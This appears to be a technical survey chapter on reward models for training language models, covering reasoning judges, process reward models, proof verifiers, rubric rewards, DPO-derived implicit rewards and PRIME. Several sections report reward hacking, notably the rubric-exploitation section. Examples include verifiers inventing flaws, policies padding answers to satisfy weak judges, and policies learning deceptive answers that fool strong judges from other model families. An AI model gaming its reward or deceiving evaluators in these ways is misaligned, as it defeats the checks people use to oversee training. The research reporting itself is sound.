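A judge that reasons before it scores writes a critique that developers can read. If it rejects a solution, the critique usually names the step it objected to, and a person can check whether the objection holds. But a judge can reach a correct verdict after a mistaken critique, and rewarding only the verdict doesn't discourage that. *EnGRICH* (2026) therefore also checks a judge's critiques against lists of key points during training.

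### Training a judge on its own verdicts

If the developer already knows which of two responses is better, they can check whether a judge's verdict is correct. They can then train the judge with reinforcement learning, much as they would train a policy on mathematics problems.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge with reinforcement learning, giving it +1 for choosing the preferred response and −1 for choosing the other. The prompt tells the judge to classify each task first. For mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself and compares the two responses with its solution. For conversation, it writes weighted grading criteria. Before reinforcement learning, the judge learned to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models.

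The table shows how often several reward models picked the preferred response on three benchmarks.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Number only | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Number only | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| RM-R1, 7B | Trained judge | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
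| RM-R1, 32B | Trained judge | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The larger judge has the best average, but the smaller one scores below a number-only model of similar size, and the number-only models lead on RewardBench. These models also had different training data. In a fairer test, Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to give only the answer. It averaged 77.4, about four points below the version that reasons.

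They also conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, which seems too strong, at least on RewardBench. There, reinforcement learning alone raised the untrained model's score from 85.8 to 89.5, while the whole recipe reached 91.4.

*J1*, by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), used no human preference data. The team made 22,000 pairs of good and bad responses. For mathematics, the bad response had a wrong answer. For general requests, it was a model's reply to an altered version of the request, so it was plausible but answered the wrong question. On PPE, a large benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter judge chose correctly in 72.9 percent of pairs with a checkable answer, compared with 66.7 percent for a 27-billion-parameter model that outputs only a score. The score-only model did better on human preferences, with 68.3 percent to the judge's 66.3. This suggests that reasoning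 helps most when the judge has to work out whether an answer is correct.

Judges that compare two responses also have position bias, meaning their verdict can change when the responses swap places. On PPE's checkable pairs, an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict 44 percent of the time. Training on both orders reduced this to 37 percent, and rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced it to 29 percent. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score each response separately, rewarding it when the better response scored higher. The order of the responses can't affect this judge, but it gave both the same score in 9 percent of pairs. It was right on 53.8 percent of pairs, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9 percent.

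Separate scores also suit GRPO better, because comparing every pair in a group of m rollouts takes m(m − 1)/2 judgements, or 120 for a group of 16. *RRC* (2026) describes a scheme that instead compares each rollout with a few fixed "anchor" responses. With four anchors, the same group would need 64 judgements.

A judge can also use extra computation by writing several critiques and voting. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that this helped its 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, more than moving to a larger model. J1 gained less, as 32 samples raised the larger J1 judge's overall PPE score from 69.6 to 70.4.

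### Judging one step at a time

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first tried prompting reasoning models to check solutions step by step. Changing a few words of the instruction could shift the F1 score on ProcessBench by three or four points. Many critiques ended without a usable verdict because the model looped, ran out of tokens or started solving the problem from scratch.

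A small amount of training fixed most of this. The team sampled critiques of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000, covering about 8,000 step labels, in which the verdict on every step matched the human label. The resulting judge, ThinkPRM, scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than a PRM that outputs only a number, built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. The base model had already learned to reason about mathematics, so it probably needed the labels mainly to learn what a good check looks like.

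ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics, by 8 percent on physics questions and 4.5 percent on programming problems. The physics set had only 86 questions, so the 8 percent gap is about seven questions.

Step labels still mattered for choosing the critiques. When Khalifa and colleagues kept every critique whose final verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, they got twice as many examples but a much worse judge. This weaker filter lets through critiques that approve B's steps.

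The method has drawbacks besides the extra compute. The judge's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them poor estimates of uncertainty. After the judge calls a step wrong, it is also more likely to reject later steps. *GenPRM* (2025) tries to make verdicts more reliable by having the judge write and run code to check a step.

### Grading proofs

A proof has no final answer to match, so its reward has to come from judging the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that DeepSeek built to do this in November 2025. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write the proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

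A verifier then learned through reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was the predicted score and s was an expert's score, provided that its output followed the required format. But the verifier could earn full reward on a bad proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. This reward hacking would make the critiques useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

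To prevent this, the team trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's critiques. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in scoring accuracy. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were used both in the reward and to measure the improvement, some of the rise may reflect its biases.

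Adding verifiers to check other verifiers could continue indefinitely, but Shao and colleagues stop after one level because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. This also let them label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof got a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

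The policy wrote a proof and then an assessment of that proof. Its reward was

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (assessment score)

again provided that the format was right. The assessment score was high only if the policy predicted the verifier's score accurately and its critique satisfied the meta-verifier. A worthless proof presented as perfect earned 0, while the same proof with an honest and accurate assessment earned 0.24.

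At test time, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results are strong evidence that a learned judge can support training on proofs. The team also reports beating GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier graded that comparison, and the policy had been trained to score well with that verifier.

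### Rubric rewards

Many tasks have no proof standard either. A good answer to a medical question has to be accurate, complete and safe, and no single check covers all of that. A rubric reward breaks the judgement into written criteria. A judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With those weights, an invented rubric for the pens problem works out like this:

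| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 8 as the price | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Works out the number of three-pen sets | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Doesn't treat 2 dollars as the price of one pen | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| States the unit | 0.3 | No | No | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0 |

The rubric separates A from B, which an answer check can't do. However, the GRPO advantages are +1.13, +0.39, +0.08 and −1.60, so training would slightly reinforce C, whose answer is wrong. Whether such partial credit helps depends on the weights, which developers have to choose by hand. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps directly.

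Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. Compared with a plain rating from 1 to 10, it produced relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

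A smaller experiment separates the effects of rubrics and reference answers:

| What the judge or the rubric writer had | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9 |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Either aid alone gives about the same improvement, and using a reference answer to write the rubric adds about four more points. But GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on the test too. The gain on multiple-choice questions, which don't have that problem, was much smaller.

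### How policies exploit rubrics and judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem with the same judge. They regularly compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models from different companies. They then calculated the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

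The weak judge made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers: it accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things a response only implied, or credited text that was merely on topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

A stronger judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, strong models preferred the trained policy only when they graded by the rubric; without it, they preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria reward an answer for including something and few penalise wrong claims, so a policy can raise its score by adding claims.

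Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes little compute to check. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks while training is going well. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway, close to the point where the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept climbing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead measures the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's. It counts only a widening gap as hacking, because a constant gap may just mean that one judge is stricter.

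Both approaches that use stronger judges assume that those judges are hard to fool, but there is reason to doubt this. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted nearly empty answers up to 35 percent of the time, although specially trained judges almost never did. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a large one, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained policies on the small judges' scores. On a fixed test set, the small judges that reasoned agreed with the large one about as well as those that didn't. But policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got lower scores from the large judge as their training reward rose, while policies trained with reasoning judges got very high ones.

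But those policies had learned to write deceptive answers that fooled the large judge as well. One policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash when GPT-4.1 was the judge. So deceptive answers learned from one judge can also fool judges from other model families. Agreement among several strong judges is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it appears, and people still need to read samples of the output.

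### Training the policy and the judge together

A fixed judge can't adapt as the policy changes. *RL Tango* (2025) trains both with reinforcement learning, updating the judge once for every three policy updates. The judge reads a solution, marks each step correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict. It gets a reward when that verdict matches an answer check, plus a smaller one for format, and it trains without step labels. The policy gets the usual reward for a right answer, plus 1/K for each of its K steps that the judge marks correct and −1/K for each it marks incorrect. In the GRPO version, the weight on these step rewards starts at 0.1 and decreases to 0.001 to limit reward hacking.

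Early in training, the judge tended to collapse into always answering "incorrect", which earned a high reward because most of the policy's solutions were wrong. The developers fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was rarer.

After 200 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 percent for GRPO with the answer check alone. It needed only 60 steps to match plain GRPO's final accuracy on MATH-500. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled from 10 to 20 percent, but that competition has only 30 problems, so a few more correct answers are enough to double the score. With longer training, the five-benchmark average rose to 49.5 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for a published model trained with implicit rewards.

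The judge averaged an F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, which is good for a model trained without step labels but far below the 73.5 of the Qwen team's PRM of the same size. Its training reward also has the familiar gap, since the judge earns full marks for calling solution B correct. Keeping a second model in training also uses more memory and requires communication between the two models, an objection raised in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025).

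A toy task, joining the last letters of words, shows why the judge has to keep learning. With the judge frozen, the policy made no progress for the first 20 training steps because the judge's step verdicts were misleading. The policy improved once those verdicts carried less weight, but it still finished below a policy trained without a judge.

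## How an outcome model yields implicit step rewards

A reward model can score steps without step labels or written critiques if it computes its score for a whole solution from token probabilities. The score is the implicit reward:

r(y) = β · log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))

Here y is a complete solution, π_θ is the language model that serves as the reward model, and π_ref is the reference model. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum with one term per token. A step's score is the sum of the terms for its tokens. A model used this way is called an implicit PRM, although Zheng and colleagues, in their survey, use the name for almost any PRM trained without step labels.

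### Direct Preference Optimization

The formula comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the usual aim of maximising the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For any reward function r, the policy that achieves this is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response to x, which is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

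r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. A developer can therefore put the log ratios straight into the comparison loss and train the language model on it:

L = −log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)))

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response y_c and halves the probability of the rejected response y_r, the loss falls to 0.626. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also proved that a log ratio can represent any reward function, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

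### From whole responses to tokens

DPO treats a whole response as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the log ratio means for each token. If s is the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added, the best policy satisfies

β · log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

V is the expected future reward under the best policy, minus that policy's expected future KL penalty. If the only reward comes at the end, r(s, a) is zero for every earlier token, so the log ratio equals the change in V. The log ratio is then an advantage, much like the step advantages discussed earlier. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same relation.

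The evidence that trained models behave this way was slight. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They then altered a correct summary of a job interview, changing the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards changed mainly at these two errors. This was an illustration, and they called for larger studies.

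They also searched for responses with high probability under the trained model, which by their theory amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidates at a time improved the win rate against reference summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which they took as a sign of over-optimisation.

### Yuan and colleagues' identity

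Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that the token-level reading doesn't depend on DPO. Let qₜ be the log ratio summed over the first t tokens:

qₜ = Σ_{i≤t} β · log(π_θ(yᵢ|y_{<i}) / π_ref(yᵢ|y_{<i}))

Their main result is that

qₜ = β · log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where E is the average over all the ways in which the reference model might continue from the first t tokens. The sum over the tokens written so far therefore also summarises the rewards of every possible ending.

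The proof needs only the fact that probabilities add up to one. By the definition of r, exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). This splits into the ratio for the first t tokens and the ratio for the rest. The first factor is the same for every continuation, so it can move outside the average. The average of the second factor is

Σ π_ref(rest) · π_θ(rest)/π_ref(rest) = Σ π_θ(rest) = 1

where every probability is conditional on the first t tokens. Only the first factor remains, and β times its logarithm is qₜ.

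The reward for a step is the change in q from the start of the step to its end. All earlier terms cancel, leaving the log ratio over that step's own tokens. Computing it requires only the two models' probabilities for the existing text, so there is no need to sample completions.

Suppose β = 1 and a solution has two possible first steps, each followed by two possible endings. The reference model gives every choice a probability of 0.5. The trained model gives one of the first steps a probability of 0.8, and the two endings that follow it 0.9 and 0.1.

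| Text | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.470 |
| First step and first ending | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.058 |
| First step and second ending | 0.25 | 0.08 | −1.139 |

The exponentials of the two complete solutions' rewards are 2.88 and 0.32. Their average is 1.6, and log 1.6 is 0.470, which equals the log ratio of the first step. The first ending adds a reward of 0.588, bringing the total to 1.058, and the second adds −1.609.

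### The bounds and the choice of β

The step's value of 0.470 lies between the plain average of the two final rewards, −0.041, and the higher of them, 1.058. Yuan and colleagues prove that this always holds. If the final rewards stay fixed, increasing β moves the value from near the maximum towards the average. In this example, the value is 0.99 for β = 0.1 and 0.02 for β = 10.

These limits correspond to soft and hard Monte Carlo step labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value in between might reduce the errors of both.

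With the paper's β of 0.05, the implicit value is usually much closer to a hard label than to a plain average. Suppose every right solution has a reward 1 higher than every wrong one. A step from which the reference model succeeds half the time is then worth only 0.035 less than a right solution, and a step from which it succeeds 1 percent of the time is worth 0.23 less. With plain averages, the shortfalls would be 0.5 and 0.99. Like a hard label, the implicit value is therefore high even for steps that rarely lead to a right solution.

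The bounds also concern the reward model's own scores for the endings, whereas Monte Carlo labels come from checking final answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to checked answers in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They sampled 16 completions from each step and gave each completion a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. If 6 of the 16 are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The formula gives 0.61 at β = 0.5 and 0.90 at β = 0.1, which correspond to the two settings they used.

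PRMs trained on these labels beat earlier ones in best-of-N selection by about 1 percent on GSM8K and 2 to 3 percent on MATH. Yuan and colleagues cite this result in support of their method. It supports using the formula to summarise real outcomes, but an implicit PRM has no real outcomes for endings that nobody sampled.

### Why the identity doesn't guarantee accurate step scores

The identity holds for any two language models, including two networks with random parameters. It therefore doesn't establish on its own that implicit process rewards measure how much each step raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome, which is how the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes them. If developers trained a model only to write "thus" instead of "so", its step scores would measure the use of "thus" and have nothing to do with mathematics, but the identity would still hold exactly.

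Step scores reflect success only if the final rewards track correctness for all the continuations that the reference model might write, and training covers only a handful of these. Suppose the training data contain only one of the solutions in the example, the one with a reward of 1.058. The trained model can produce that total by giving the solution's two parts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, which makes the step rewards 0.470 and 0.588. It can also use 0.9 and 0.8, which swaps the two rewards, or 0.72 and 1, which makes them 0.365 and 0.693. The loss is the same in each case because it depends only on the total. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the credit given to individual steps as "only weakly identified".

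Even perfect final rewards would yield a value rather than a judgement of correctness, so solution B's total would still be as high as A's. The value also depends on how well the reference model continues a solution, which may differ greatly from how well a policy does so after long training.

### Training with cross-entropy loss

DPO needs a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues also trained implicit PRMs with a cross-entropy loss, which can use single solutions:

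L = −[l · log σ(r(y)) + (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(r(y)))]

The loss resembles an ordinary ORM's, but it uses the log ratio in place of an extra layer's output and applies the outcome label l once to the whole solution instead of at every token.

σ(r(y)) can't be taken literally as the probability that a solution is right, although the formula treats it as one. Before the first token, q is zero, so by the identity exp(r/β) must average 1 over the reference model's solutions to a problem. With β = 0.05, a reward of 0.5 requires the trained model to make a solution about 22,000 times as probable as the reference model does, so at most about one in 22,000 of the reference model's solutions can earn a reward that high. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the reward model can almost never give a fresh solution from the reference model more than a 62 percent chance of being right, even when it is clearly right. DPO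 avoids this problem because it compares solutions to the same prompt, and any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels. Either loss can still rank solutions to the same problem well.

### Choosing among solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained their reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems. They sampled eight solutions to each problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labelled them by checking the answers. The reward models started from this same model, which also served as the reference. Besides DPO and cross-entropy, the team tried two other losses from preference learning, NCA on pairs of solutions and KTO on single solutions.

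They tested each reward model by best-of-N selection on MATH-500, scoring a solution by its lowest step reward. For comparison, they trained two PRMs on the same problems and solutions, one with Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and the other with AutoPSV, which trains an outcome verifier and derives step labels from its predictions. They also tested six public reward models, of which two PRMs from the RLHFlow project did best. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 64 candidates from each of three generators, and the average over all three with 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

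| Reward model | Mistral, 7B | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | – |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV labels | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
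| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B, no reward training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that all four losses produce strong PRMs that outperform the baselines. The results support this for DPO and NCA, but cross-entropy was 0.6 points better than Math-Shepherd overall and no better with 64 candidates, and KTO was worse than Math-Shepherd. The cross-entropy and KTO models selected answers less accurately than a plain majority vote. Both beat it when their scores were used to weight the votes, and cross-entropy was then the best of the four.

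The last row of the table is a control in which the team scored each step only by its log probability under the original Llama model, with no reward training. This did as well as the KTO and AutoPSV models, so a good part of the benefit of selection came from knowledge the model already had. DPO training added 4.6 points.

### Cost, step labels and the reference model

The clearest advantage of an implicit PRM is that training it takes less computation. Collecting the data and training the PRM took 38.8 times as much computation with Math-Shepherd as with the cross-entropy version, because Math-Shepherd needs many completions to label steps. The saving matters most when developers have to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes, as in PRIME. Using an implicit PRM takes more computation than using an ordinary one, since two models have to process every solution. Generating and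 scoring the candidates together took about 50 percent more GPU time than with an ordinary PRM when the generator had 7 billion parameters, but only 10 percent more when it had 70 billion.

Adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems. Training with cross-entropy improved on a single attempt even with one solution per problem, while DPO did poorly with two because many problems then didn't have both a right and a wrong solution. Adding general or programming prompts didn't consistently help.

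Step labels didn't help either. Yuan and colleagues trained the DPO model further on their own Math-Shepherd labels, raising the implicit reward of steps marked good and lowering that of steps marked bad. The overall average fell from 50.4 to 50.1 percent. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and another training method might have used them better. Best-of-N is also a poor test of step labels, as the Qwen team's comparison of label sources showed.

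Dropping the reference model made little difference. When the team scored steps with the DPO-trained model's log probabilities alone, accuracy with 64 candidates averaged 52.9 percent over the three generators, against 52.7 percent with the reference. They point out that the identity still holds if the reference gives every token the same probability. But the average in the identity then runs over random strings of tokens, which shouldn't show whether a step leads to the right answer. The good results without a reference must therefore have another explanation. Dropping the reference also penalises long steps, because every extra token lowers the log probability.

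Yuan and colleagues also had the reward models solve MATH-500 themselves:

| Model | Problems solved, % |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B before reward training | 45.2 |
| After DPO | 25.8 |
| After cross-entropy | 28.6 |
| After NCA | 35.6 |
| After KTO | 46.6 |

They call this an unexpected trade-off between judging solutions and writing them. By definition, the trained model's probability for a solution is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If this factor were generally larger for right solutions, the trained model would solve more problems than the reference model. After DPO it solved far fewer, so some of the highest implicit rewards must go to wrong solutions. (This argument is exact only if both models sample from their full distributions.) These wrong solutions may be too rare among the reference model's samples to affect best-of-64, but training a policy on the reward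 would push it towards them.

### Finding wrong steps

Yuan and colleagues tested their step scores only by using them to choose among whole solutions. Two later studies tested implicit PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of PRM on Math-Shepherd's solutions. Gao, Chen and colleagues trained theirs on solutions from their own policies. Both studies also proposed new ways to learn step scores from outcome labels. The table gives average F1 scores.

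| Study | Base model | Implicit PRM | Monte Carlo labels | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 3B | 30.9 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 32.5 | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B | 25.4 | – | 39.1 |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1B | 27.9 | – | 34.0 |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 3B | 30.0 | – | 38.3 |
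| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | 42.2 | – | 45.6 |

The implicit PRMs located errors better than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. This is some evidence that outcome training puts information about steps into the log ratio. But all of these PRMs scored far below the Qwen team's PRM trained on consensus labels, which scored 73.5.

In best-of-N selection, however, Jia and colleagues found that the implicit PRM chose a right answer on 49.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 53.8 percent for Math-Shepherd and 50.2 percent for a majority vote. These figures are averages over three generators and up to 64 candidates. With solutions from the weakest generator, the implicit PRM's accuracy fell from 19.0 to 17.6 percent as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64, while the majority vote's rose from 18.2 to 22.8 percent. These results conflict with the advantage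 over Math-Shepherd that Yuan and colleagues reported. The conflict may be due to the training data, because Yuan and colleagues used solutions written by the reference model, while Jia and colleagues used solutions from other models.

Gao, Chen and colleagues found their implicit PRMs competitive at choosing among the policy's own solutions, despite low ProcessBench scores. Some of this weakness may come from the change of format, since their training solutions were divided into labelled actions such as "assess" and "verify", and ProcessBench solutions are not. Scoring each step by the log ratio over its own tokens located errors better than the running total used in earlier work.

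Their new method keeps the log ratio but applies the outcome label at every token, as Cobbe and colleagues did with the first verifiers. It divides the running total at each token by the number of tokens so far, and training raises the result in correct solutions and lowers it in wrong ones. The step scores no longer depend on how the model divides up a single total.

Jia and colleagues instead use an ordinary output layer, which estimates after each step the probability pₜ that the solution already contains an error. The estimate for the whole solution is a weighted average:

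p = Σ wₜ · pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

The steps that look most faulty get the most weight because one wrong step makes a solution wrong. Taking only the highest pₜ failed because the model learned to make a meaningful prediction only after the last step, which made it an ORM. The team chose α = 1 by its F1 on one of ProcessBench's four parts, so the score on that part is slightly inflated. The method also assumes that every solution with a right answer has no errors, so its training labels are wrong for solutions like B.

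Gao, Chen and colleagues also varied how heavily their loss weights different parts of a solution. For the smallest Qwen model, emphasising late tokens rather than early ones raised the best-of-N result on MATH-500 from 43.1 to 46.5 percent but lowered F1 on ProcessBench from 40.1 to 37.2. Late in a solution, the score can depend on the answer itself, which helps in choosing a solution but not in finding where one went wrong.

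## Training on implicit rewards and where they fail

Training an implicit reward model takes only outcome labels, which reinforcement learning already produces when a script checks the policy's answers. The reward model can therefore keep training on the policy's latest solutions. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called PRIME, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name.

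### PRIME step by step

PRIME starts with three copies of one language model: the policy, the implicit reward model and a frozen reference. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, four in the main experiments.
2. A script checks the final answers, or runs the code against tests, and a filter drops some problems according to how many solutions were right.
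3. The reward model and the reference compute a log ratio for every token.
4. The trainer updates the reward model on these solutions and their outcome labels, using the cross-entropy loss.
5. The trainer combines the token rewards with the outcome reward to get an advantage for each token.
6. The policy takes a PPO-style clipped update.

In the first round, the reward model and the reference are identical, so every token reward is zero and the policy learns only from the answer check. By default, the reward model computes the token rewards before its update in step 4. Recomputing them after the update made the reward model more accurate but hardly changed the policy's results.

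In its simplest form, the advantage of token t is

Aₜ = r_o(y) + Σ_{s≥t} r_φ(y_s)

where r_o(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_φ(y_s) is the implicit reward of token s. The version that worked best also applies the leave-one-out rule.

The earlier two-step example shows the effect if we treat each step as one token and assume the first ending is right. The right solution has token rewards of 0.470 and 0.588, so its advantages are 2.06 and 1.59. The wrong solution has token rewards of 0.470 and −1.609, so its advantages are −1.14 and −1.61. Its second step, where it went wrong, has a more negative advantage than its first.

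### Gains over the answer check

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked responses, mostly in mathematics and programming, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 150,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks after 240 training steps.

| Algorithm | Answer check only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 38.1 | 41.0 |
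| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

(The published average for leave-one-out with the answer check is 36.9, but the seven scores behind it average 38.1.)

PRIME also needed 40 percent as many steps to reach the same training reward. Each step took 28 percent longer, so it reached that reward in about half the time.

After 592 steps, the model averaged 48.9 percent on the five mathematics benchmarks, up from 32.2 before reinforcement learning. Most of this 16.7-point gain probably comes from reinforcement learning in general, although Cui and colleagues present it as PRIME's. After 240 steps, training with the answer check alone had raised the average to 42.4, compared with 45.7 for PRIME.

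Another group, which was testing a competing method described below, found a smaller benefit when it replicated the comparison. After 432 steps, PRIME averaged 33.4 percent on the same seven benchmarks, compared with 32.3 percent for GRPO with the answer check. PRIME did worse than GRPO on three of the seven.

PRIME's advantage in training time is clearer in comparison with VinePPO, which estimates the value of intermediate points in a solution by sampling completions. VinePPO took 13.9 hours to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model to 18.4 percent accuracy on MATH-500, while PRIME reached 18.8 percent in 1.2 hours.

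Cui and colleagues also tried PRIME on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and writes long chains of reasoning. In 330 steps, its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 52.0 percent. The extra time per step fell to about 18 percent, because writing long solutions takes up most of the time. They did not do a matching run with the answer check alone, so it is unclear how much the token rewards contributed.

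### Why the reward model has to keep learning

Cui and colleagues tested how much the policy's drift harms a fixed reward model. They used a reward model already trained on solutions from several Llama and Qwen models, and measured how often it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. Its accuracy started high and gradually fell when they kept it fixed, but rose when they updated it on the policy's solutions.

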